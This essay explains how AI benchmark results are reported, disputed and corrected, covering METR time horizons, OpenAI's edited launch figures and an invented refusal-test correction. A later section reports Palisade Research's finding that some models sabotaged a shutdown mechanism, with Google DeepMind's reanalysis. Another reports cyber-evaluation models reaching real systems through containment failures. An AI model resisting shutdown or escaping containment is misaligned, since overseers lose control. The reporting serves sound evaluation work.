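Tasks that take a person 30 minutes turned out to be, on average, hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The flexible curves predicted held-out results better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the improvement in prediction came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, largely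 from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AIs, the methods nearly agree.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's overall ability without converting it into minutes, and these estimates correlated almost perfectly with METR's horizons (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit). METR's chart therefore seems to record the AIs' ability on these tasks well, even though its unit is misleading for part of the range. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that longer tasks could bring new flat or steep stretches, and suggest publishing diagnostic plots alongside the horizons so that readers can spot such stretches. The November update, which added longer tasks, has an appendix on time-horizon diagnostics.

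Extrapolating is riskier than describing the past. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four reasonable models of progress fit METR's results about equally well but give very different forecasts. He also argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude, far more than Barry's alternatives suggest. In a robustness check posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, changes to the analysis moved the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons of individual models were less stable. Kwa said roughly the same in January, though Moss's result supports Kwa's extrapolation less than it supports his slope.

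*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and compared METR's curve with one that falls exponentially with human time. The two curves gave closely matching rankings and similar horizons. The study calls the horizons useful summaries of one benchmark and advises against treating them as universal constants, because they depend on the people who set the times and on the type of task.

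In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its peers, so the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers. The criticism of the tasks is strong, and METR had already listed many of the differences from real work, such as automatic scoring and the absence of other agents. A biased sample of engineers would affect the trend less. If METR's human times were all ten times too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time wouldn't change. At one doubling every seven months, horizons would reach any given length about two years later than METR expected. The trend would be distorted only if that factor grew with task length, which was Cunningham's worry.

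### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

Ramez Naam bases his criticism, published on the day of METR's November update, on data from inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that AI models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an adjustment in the models' favour for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times higher than the Google figure and 33 times higher than the OpenAI one.

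Those estimates come from a rule of thumb that converts scores on a broader index of AI capability into time horizons, not from METR's measurements. They imply 80% horizons of about six and nine hours, while the latest measured value that Naam cites is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. He also accepts that the engineers METR timed could be up to ten times slower than specialists who know the work. If the full tenfold difference applied, gaps of three to four times would remain, which would still be serious but far smaller than 41 times.

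Naam also claims that progress inside OpenAI has been much slower than the charts predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If success falls with task length along a curve like METR's, and typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon would have risen from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months. But the 80% horizon would have risen only from about 13 minutes to 16.

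This is a rough calculation from four percentages, and it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those the percentages came from. But it shows how Naam could be right about slow progress at 80% while the 50% horizon doubled nearly as fast as on METR's chart. The 80% figure matters more to a company that wants to leave agents unsupervised. The type of work also matters, since OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

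METR's position is closer to Naam's than his title suggests. In his January note for METR, Kwa had already written that its tasks were more isolated and better defined than real work, and that employees of AI companies would be faster than the people it timed. He added that anyone who wanted to convert horizons into a research speedup would have to measure how long people spend writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. METR has since looked at research speed directly, in its assessment of Anthropic. It still defends the horizon as a measure of the rate of progress on a particular kind of task. Naam says that the charts may be right about the benchmark, and that the mistake is applying them to the real world.

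### What survives a retelling

Kwa told MIT Technology Review that he expects other people to strip out the caveats, and some have. Natural 20, a newsletter, wrote that Opus 4.5 could "reliably" complete tasks of over five hours, when the figure was for a 50% success rate. It gave 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval stretching up to 98 hours, or "more than two full work weeks". It presented the interval as a reason for alarm, but the 98-hour upper limit mainly means that METR had too few tasks that were hard enough for the model to fail. The 14.5-hour estimate has since dropped to 12 hours, which is about what the March correction would produce.

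Other writers kept more of the stated limits. Lee quoted METR's David Rein, who warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee also told readers they could see the interval by hovering over the dot for Opus 4.6 on METR's website, which may be one reason people miss it. The Decoder gave both the 50% and 80% figures for Opus 4.5 and reported that the upper limit was probably noise. But it also said that the test covered only 14 samples, when METR's suite had 170 tasks.

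Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* relayed METR's warning about noisy measurements, but said METR tests how long AI systems can handle difficult tasks autonomously. That wording can easily be misread in the same way as Banyan Hill's. Newsroom America correctly explained that the times are how long the tasks take humans, but said the original plot showed a doubling every four months. Kwa gives six to seven months for the original study, and the faster rate comes from more recent models.

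In these few examples, the articles preserved the warnings about precision better than the definition of the time horizon. A handful of articles can't establish how common that is, but losing the definition would be worse than losing the warnings, because a reader who believes an AI can work alone for 12 hours learns little from hearing that the true figure might be 5 or 66.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, makes a similar complaint about the reaction to METR's time horizon estimate of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. He says people overlooked that the figure was for 50% success and covered only software tasks, and he is right about both limits. He also argues that METR hadn't run out of difficult tasks, because models still had plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95% success. Models did have that room, but METR would need many more tasks to measure a 95% horizon well.

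### What research on health news suggests

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on how caveats about AI benchmarks get passed on to readers. The closest evidence concerns health research, where journalists write stories from university and journal press releases.

Sumner and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. A third of the press releases made stronger causal claims than the papers did. When a press release exaggerated in this way, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. Exaggerated press releases didn't clearly get more coverage. The study was observational, so press officers and journalists may have independently exaggerated the same findings, but it suggests that much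 of the distortion was already in the press releases.

Adams and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in a randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news*, with 312 press releases and 2,257 news stories. They tried matching the headline and main claim to the strength of the evidence, and adding an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. Press offices didn't always use the version they were assigned. Comparing the groups as assigned, 56% of news headlines matched the evidence with the first change and 52% without it. Comparing the press releases as issued, the figures were 60% and 32%. The second difference is much larger, but that comparison is no longer randomised, and the press officers who accepted careful wording may have differed in other ways.

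The explicit statements did worse. In the comparison of press releases as issued, about 20% of news stories included such a statement when the press release had one, and almost none did when it didn't. The other 80% or so left it out, much as Kwa would predict. Neither change seemed to reduce news coverage.

Publishers also worry that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments on 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. The experiments covered topics such as immigration and global warming, where official ranges tend to be far narrower than METR's 5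 to 66 hours. A range that wide might reduce trust more, perhaps rightly.

Many people now read summaries written by AI models. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models tended to state findings more broadly than the originals did, even when prompted for accuracy, and the three worst overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain broad generalisations. These percentages may not apply to current models, since the ones tested are now old, but a publisher can't assume that a chatbot will restore a missing caveat.

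The effects in the health findings probably run in the same direction for AI results, but their size may differ. Health journalists have heard for years that correlation isn't causation, but before METR's chart, few people had seen tasks measured by how long they take humans. AI results also spread through posts and newsletters whose authors may never see a press release. Witkin notes that people repeatedly share screenshots of METR's chart, and these omit any caveats on the surrounding page.

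Still, the trial by Adams and colleagues supports building a limit into the main claim rather than adding it in a separate sentence. METR did this in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which gave the 50% horizon as between 75 and 350 minutes, followed by the point estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes in brackets. The developer in the invented example could write that its model "refused 94% of 200 harmful requests in English", because a journalist is more likely to copy two words inside the claim than a later sentence about untested languages. On a chart, the safest place for the limit is the axis label, such as "human working time for software tasks that the AI passes half the time".

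## Answering a challenge and correcting a published number

Even if a result is carefully worded, somebody may rerun the test and get a different one. The publisher then has to find out why and, if the published number was wrong, tell the people who relied on it. Publishers may be tempted to avoid investigating by saying that results always vary, or to change the number on a web page quietly instead of announcing the correction.

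### From a disputed number to a decision

1. Rerun the original command with the original software and checkpoint. If the developer in the invented example gets about 188 refusals again, its setup and the outsider's must differ somewhere. If it now gets about 178, either something has changed on its own side, such as the model behind a name, or the first result was lucky.
2. Find the first point where the two runs differ. The order to check is the prompts, the messages the harness actually sent, the model's replies, the grader's verdicts and the final arithmetic, because an early difference affects everything after it.
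3. Classify the cause.
4. Defend, narrow, correct or withdraw the claim.
5. Record the change, with its date and reason, wherever the old number appeared.

A program can compare prompts and messages in seconds, but two sets of replies will rarely match word for word, so each side can run its grader on the other's saved replies. If the two graders give different verdicts on the same replies, the grading differs, and if the same grader gives different verdicts on the two sets, the model or its settings probably differ.

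Almost any two benchmark runs differ in some way, so a developer that wants to excuse its published number will usually find a difference to cite. That difference explains the gap between the two scores only if changing it alone changes the score.

| What the developer finds | What should happen to the claim |
|---|---|
| The results differ no more than repeated runs usually do | Defend it, and publish the usual variation |
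| The outsider tested something outside the stated scope, such as a later checkpoint | Defend it, and make the scope easier to find |
| Both setups are reasonable but give different results | Narrow it to the setup that produced the number |
| The developer's run or grading had a fault | Correct it, and look for the same fault in other results |
| The test can't support the claim, or nobody can reconstruct the run | Withdraw it |

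### The 14 prompts that changed

The developer announced 188 refusals out of 200 and the outsider counted 178. If these were two separate samples of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.94 × 0.06/200 + 0.89 × 0.11/200) ≈ 2.8 points

The 5-point gap is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The developer could say that the difference isn't statistically significant and say nothing more.

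That would be a mistake, because both sides used the same 200 prompts. The formula allows for the luck of drawing easy or hard prompts, which can't explain a difference between two runs on identical ones. Suppose each side sent every prompt once, and a comparison of the verdicts gives this result:

| | Refused in the rerun | Answered in the rerun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused originally | 176 | 12 | 188 |
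| Answered originally | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 178 | 22 | 200 |

Only 14 prompts changed. If nothing but chance separates the runs, each of those prompts was as likely to change in one direction as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 is

p = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.013

The numbers in brackets count the ways of getting 0, 1 or 2 changes in the rarer direction. This is an exact McNemar test. Chance would produce such a split about once in 77 comparisons, so noise is a poor but possible explanation. The same table gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 8.6 points for the difference.

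The test treats the prompts as independent. If the 12 newly answered prompts were all paraphrases of two requests, they would be much weaker evidence. The test also assumes that neither side picked its run from several. If single runs typically vary by about 3 refusals, the best of five will tend to be 3 or 4 refusals above the average, and a later run will probably look worse even if nothing has changed. The developer therefore has to check how many times it ran the benchmark before publishing.

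A small p-value doesn't show which run was right, either. To find out, somebody has to read the 14 pairs of replies, which shouldn't take long. Suppose that in 11 of the 12 newly answered cases, the original reply opens with a warning and stops mid-sentence. The developer finds that its internal script cut off every reply after 100 tokens (about 75 English words). Its published command didn't include that limit, so in the outsider's run the model finished the warning and then gave the instructions.

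The developer repeats its original run and gets 187. It then raises the limit, changes nothing else and gets 178. The original count was reproducible, but it was wrong for a claim about users, who see whole replies.

### A reply to the outsider

The developer in the invented example could post this reply:

> Correction, 12 May. On 3 March we announced that our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts. That figure was too high. If we count a reply as a refusal only when it contains nothing that would help someone carry out the request, the model refused 178 of 200 harmful prompts (89%), with one attempt per prompt.
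>
> An outside researcher reran our test and got 178 refusals, where we had reported 188. Twelve prompts had changed from refused to answered, and two had changed the other way. Chance alone would rarely produce such a split. When we repeated our original run, we got 187. Our script had cut off replies after 100 tokens, which hid harmful instructions further on. We also left this limit out of the command we published. With a limit of 2,000 tokens and nothing else changed, we get 178 too.
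>
> This command, with version 1.1 of our test file, runs the corrected test:

```
inspect eval refusal_test.py \
    --model provider/model-march \
    --temperature 1 \
    --max-tokens 2000 \
    --epochs 1 \
    --log-dir logs
```

> The result covers single-message requests in English, sent to our March checkpoint with all safeguards on. For similar prompts, we estimate a refusal rate between 84% and 93%. We have not tested other languages, longer conversations or repeated rephrasing of a request. An AI model graded the replies, and two reviewers read all 200 and confirmed the total. We have published the prompts, the logs of all three runs and the original announcement. We used the same script for our April result on self-harm prompts and have marked that result as under review.

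A press officer might prefer to say that the company had "updated its methodology". That would be true, but readers wouldn't learn that the first number was wrong. The estimated range would have to be wider if many of the prompts were paraphrases.

If the developer used the 94% to justify a decision, the reply also needs to address that decision. Suppose the developer's policy required a refusal rate of at least 90% before release. The corrected figure is below that, so the developer would also have to say whether the model stays on sale, and why. Otherwise the more important claim, that the model met the release policy, would still depend on a number the developer had withdrawn.

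### The edits to GPT-6 Astra's launch figures

OpenAI published its launch page for GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026. It soon took the page down, then put it back with different numbers. OpenAI said it couldn't disclose why it had removed the page, but that the reasons had nothing to do with the scores. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies and found changed numbers for five benchmarks. The last column of the table comes from a 5 September copy of the page.

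| Score | First copy | After republication | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination benchmark, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Recent ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
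| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Terminal-Bench, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |

Fable 5.1's mathematics score had a further stop on the way, at 83% on 4 September.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have a few percentage points of noise, depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its "best estimate of available model performance". That is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't explain why the hallucination rate was changed to 2% in the afternoon and back to 4.2% the next day. Noise can explain why two runs differ, but a publisher still has to explain why it switched between their results.

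Readers also can't tell whether noise is a plausible explanation, because they don't know how many items the benchmark has. If it had 200, a fall from 4.2% to 2% would be about 1.3 standard errors between separate samples, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 items, it would be about 2.8 standard errors, and chance would be an unlikely cause. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy looked for the number of items in the system card and couldn't find it. They told Forlini that the card gave "barely any details about the evaluation".

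Readers may also misunderstand what the rate counts. Elsewhere on its launch page, OpenAI says that in one test Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. The rates of 4.2% and 12.2% fit that ratio, so they may come from the same test. If they do, the "hallucination rate" counts a model's false claims about itself, not its factual errors in general.

Reuel and Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. They pointed out that a company can do this very quickly and that it helps with marketing. The edits in the table are mixed, although The Next Web thought they ran mostly one way. The changes to mathematics and coding favoured Astra, as did the change to the hallucination benchmark if one compares the two rates as a ratio. But the edits to ExploitBench and HealthBench favoured other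 models, and OpenAI reversed most of the edits that had helped Astra noticeably. The evidence that OpenAI was trying to flatter Astra is therefore fairly weak, though there is strong evidence that it changed numbers without telling readers.

OpenAI discloses a less obvious kind of selection in the small print, where it says that its scores are the maximum at any level of reasoning effort. An early draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the page now gives 99.9%. ARC Prize got the same two scores in the same harness, 98.6% at the highest effort level and 99.9% two levels below, so OpenAI may have switched to the better run. That follows its stated rule, but choosing the highest score when each level was run only once favors lucky runs.

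The ExploitBench edit got a proper explanation only afterwards, in a footnote in the 5 September copy. This version of the benchmark has 20 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The footnote says that Sol's 5.5% is an artifact of a 300-turn limit that real customers wouldn't face, and that Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Readers can now compare Astra's 39% with either figure, which gives Astra a lead of about sevenfold or a little over threefold. But the explanation doesn't quite match what OpenAI had told Forlini, that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level customers couldn't buy.

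Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the edits, because checkpoints, settings and grading are often still changing in the last days before a launch. He proposed a norm that companies report what changed about a test whenever they revise a score. OpenAI could have done this in a few lines. An entry for the hallucination benchmark could have given the old and new values, the time of the change, the difference between the two runs and the number of items.

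OpenAI already keeps a record of this kind in the dated change log at the start of Astra's system card. In the entry for 22 September, OpenAI reported that it had revised Astra's HealthBench scores because of a misconfiguration, but it didn't give the old scores or explain the mistake. Copies of the launch page from before that date show 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, and the corrected card shows 64.7%. A reader without an old copy couldn't tell how much the correction mattered, or that this score was now higher than the one OpenAI had advertised.

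### Meta's denial over Llama 4

Meta faced a more serious accusation in 2025. According to Forlini, reports claimed it had boosted the scores of its Llama 4 model by publishing results from an internal version rather than the one the public could use. Meta denied this. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

LeCun's remark undermines the denial, but readers can't learn from a single word which scores were wrong, by how much, or what somebody had done to them. A publisher can honestly report results from an internal version if it labels them. Meta needed to publish a table listing the exact checkpoint behind each number, next to scores for the released model under the same setup. If the two sets had matched, they would have refuted the accusation. If they hadn't, Meta could have narrowed its claim to the internal version and given customers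 the released model's lower scores.

### When the benchmark itself is wrong

Sometimes the benchmark itself is faulty, and every published score that depends on it needs to be reviewed. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two tests of fixing real software, and withdrew its support for them, while Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath and kept it. An outside company, OpenZeppelin, audited EVMbench, a benchmark of AI agents' skill with security flaws in blockchain programs.

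Withdrawing support for a benchmark is the right response if it can no longer justify the claims people make with it, for instance because too many of its tests reject correct answers. A company that has cited the benchmark in years of announcements should also add a warning to those old scores, or people will keep citing them without one. An audit by an outsider avoids the suspicion that a company drops a test when it stops winning, but outsiders can have interests too. OpenZeppelin, for example, sells security audits of the sort that AI agents might one day replace.

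FrontierMath shows why a correction needs a new version number. Epoch's June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, and the hardest tier now has 43 problems. Scores from before and after the update come from different tests, even for the same model. OpenAI handles this well on its launch page by labelling its scores "v2".

However, the page doesn't give the number of problems behind its percentages. The scores of 97.6%, 90.2%, 87.8%, 80.5%, 78% and 73.2% match 40, 37, 36, 33, 32 and 30 correct answers out of 41, so OpenAI probably used 41 of the 43 problems. If so, Fable 5.1's drop from 87.8% to 78% was a difference of four problems. A Filipino version of the page from 10 September lists Claude Fable 5 at 90.2%, while the English copy from five days earlier lists it at 87.8%, a difference of one problem. Printing the number of correct answers beside each percentage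 would have made these changes much easier to interpret.

Correcting the items can also move a score in the developer's favor. Suppose an audit of the invented test finds that 20 of the 200 "harmful" prompts are harmless, and that the model answered 8 of them. Removing all 20 leaves 176 refusals out of 180, or 97.8%. The correction is legitimate, but the developer should make it for every model in its comparisons, and should look for bad prompts among those its model refused as well as those it answered. If it had checked only the 12 failures and removed the 8 harmless prompts among them, it would have reported 188 out of 192, or 97.9%. The score would be about the same, but the test would still contain 12 harmless prompts that a good model ought to answer.

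### Did the models resist being shut down?

Most of the disputes so far concern a percentage. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published a result for which people's explanation of the counts mattered more than the counts themselves. Palisade gave models a series of simple maths problems. After the third, a message warned that asking for the next one would shut the computer down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on.

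The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that when Palisade told the models to allow a shutdown, all the Claude, Gemini and Grok models complied, but some OpenAI models still resisted. In its summary, the newsletter wrote that "Increasingly smart systems really want to preserve themselves", which attributes a motive to the models, although the test recorded only their behavior.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt the test from transcripts that Palisade had released. The team's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the models were trying to finish their assigned task. The user had asked them to solve mathematics problems and to comply with a shutdown, without saying which took priority. The team varied the instructions to test this explanation.

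| Version of the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 episodes each | OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, 500 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | Complied in 7% | Not reported |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | Complied in 84% | Not reported |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority over everything else | Complied in 100% | No resistance |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | Complied in 100% | No resistance |
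| Shutdown comes only after the model has finished the task | Complied in 100% | No resistance |

The 7% looks much worse than anything Palisade reported about Gemini because the two teams counted different events. Palisade counted successful sabotage, while Google DeepMind counted any action other than immediately asking for the next problem. A model therefore failed Google DeepMind's test if it submitted its answers early or looked at a file before complying. This stricter definition also explains why Gemini, when instructed to allow shutdown, complied in all of Palisade's runs but in only 84% of Google DeepMind's.

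The team noticed that in some of those failures Gemini was trying to comply, and did nothing because it thought this was how to accept the shutdown. The clarified instructions therefore also told it to keep asking for problems. So the rise from 84% to 100% followed two changes, a clear priority and a clearer procedure, and the published percentages don't separate their effects. The control in the last row of the table is cleaner because it removes the conflict rather than adding an emphatic order.

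Palisade had meanwhile run further tests, varying the wording of the instructions and whether they appeared in the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Clearer instructions reduced the resistance but didn't eliminate it. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own version of the test, that wording also worked less well than Google DeepMind's. A good reply should swap one component in this way. Here, the swap suggests that much of the disagreement came from the exact words of the prompt, not from an error on either side.

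The two teams' claims are now narrower than the headlines and mostly compatible. Palisade can claim that some leading models interfered with a shutdown to keep working, in some cases despite an instruction to allow it. Google DeepMind can claim that three models complied every time under its own wording, and that this test therefore provides little evidence of a survival drive. It doesn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere. A true failure rate of about 0.3% would still be consistent with no failures in 1,000 independent episodes, and the team accepts that a larger sample might show some resistance.

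The result also doesn't rule out self-preservation. An explicit order could override a mild preference for survival as easily as it could clear up a misunderstanding. A commenter on the post made a related objection, that a model which avoids shutdown to finish a task is already showing the reasoning that worries safety researchers. Being switched off would obstruct almost any goal, so a capable model might resist it without valuing survival for its own sake. On this view, clear instructions only hide the problem in one case. One of the researchers replied that protecting the current task is different from having learned to protect oneself in general. The researcher thought the first was enough to explain the results, so they were no longer evidence of the second.

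More reruns won't settle that argument, because the two sides largely agree on what the models did. The argument also matters less for safety than it might seem, because people often give ambiguous instructions, and an agent that misunderstands its priorities can still disable a shutdown script. Google DeepMind describes the result as evidence of accident risk, which is itself a serious claim.

Gemini's written reasoning also suggests that it sometimes treated the test as a puzzle. In the version without advance mention of a shutdown, the reasoning in 33% of non-compliant episodes included speculation that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. With the advance warning, the share was 89%, but there were far fewer non-compliant episodes. As with AISI's simulated attacks, such suspicions make the behaviour a less reliable guide to what the model would do if it believed the situation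 was real.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical analysis, separates three claims that people tend to conflate: that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems will probably do so unless somebody intervenes, and that they will resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's results support the first claim. The analysis examines whether they are enough to support the third, and notes that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. A fair summary of Palisade's work should therefore name the models that resisted and the instructions they had.

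### Records for a fault found later

Someone may discover a fault months after a test, when the people who ran it have moved on to other work. A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, raises a question for anyone who buys an AI evaluation: if the evaluator learns in three months that it misconfigured a harness, can it tell which customers' runs used that configuration?

The question comes from the security incidents of summer 2026. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three cases where its models had reached real systems. OpenAI disclosed a test in which a supposedly isolated environment could reach the internet, and a made-up target name happened to match a real site. Irregular, the company that ran the OpenAI test, later said its customers' disclosures all stemmed from the same problem in one scenario.

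These were failures of containment, but an environment with unexpected internet access can also spoil a score if, for example, the model looks up the answers. The publisher would then need to know which results came from that environment, and a contractual promise that it was isolated wouldn't help.

The commentary recommends a dated record for every run. It would include the version of the environment or harness, the network access actually in force, the targets, the model and safeguard settings, whether customers shared the system, and an identifier for the stored evidence. Much of this could go in the manifest that Moghadasi and Ghaderi want harnesses to write automatically. The harness has to record the settings it actually used, including defaults that nobody typed. In the invented example, the published command didn't include the 100-token limit, so a record copied from that command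 would have left it out too.

With such records, the developer could search for every run with that limit. Suppose it has published 30 results since January and the search finds that 9 of them used the limit. It can mark those 9 as under review on the same day and leave the other 21 alone. Without the records, it would have to repeat all 30 tests or cast doubt on all of them, and some of the hosted models might no longer exist.

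The records a publisher needs to correct a number depend on the type of fault. METR's March 2026 correction concerned the curve it had fitted to its results, so METR could recalculate from the old passes and failures without rerunning any model. To correct a grading fault, a publisher also needs the models' replies so it can regrade them. If the fault affected what the model saw or was able to write, as the token limit did, the publisher has to rerun the affected tests, and even complete logs can only show which ones those are.

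Settings and verdicts are cheap to store, but long transcripts are less so, and some replies are too dangerous to keep without strict controls. A sensible minimum is to keep the settings and verdicts indefinitely, and the replies for as long as the publisher or anyone else relies on the result. According to the commentary, logs often expire before anyone asks for them.

It also recommends that contracts require evaluators to notify customers of a serious fault in any system used for their runs, even if another customer's test revealed the fault. Customers could then ask for a list of their affected runs. A developer that publishes an outside evaluator's number should ask for the same terms, because otherwise it may keep defending a result that the evaluator already knows is wrong.
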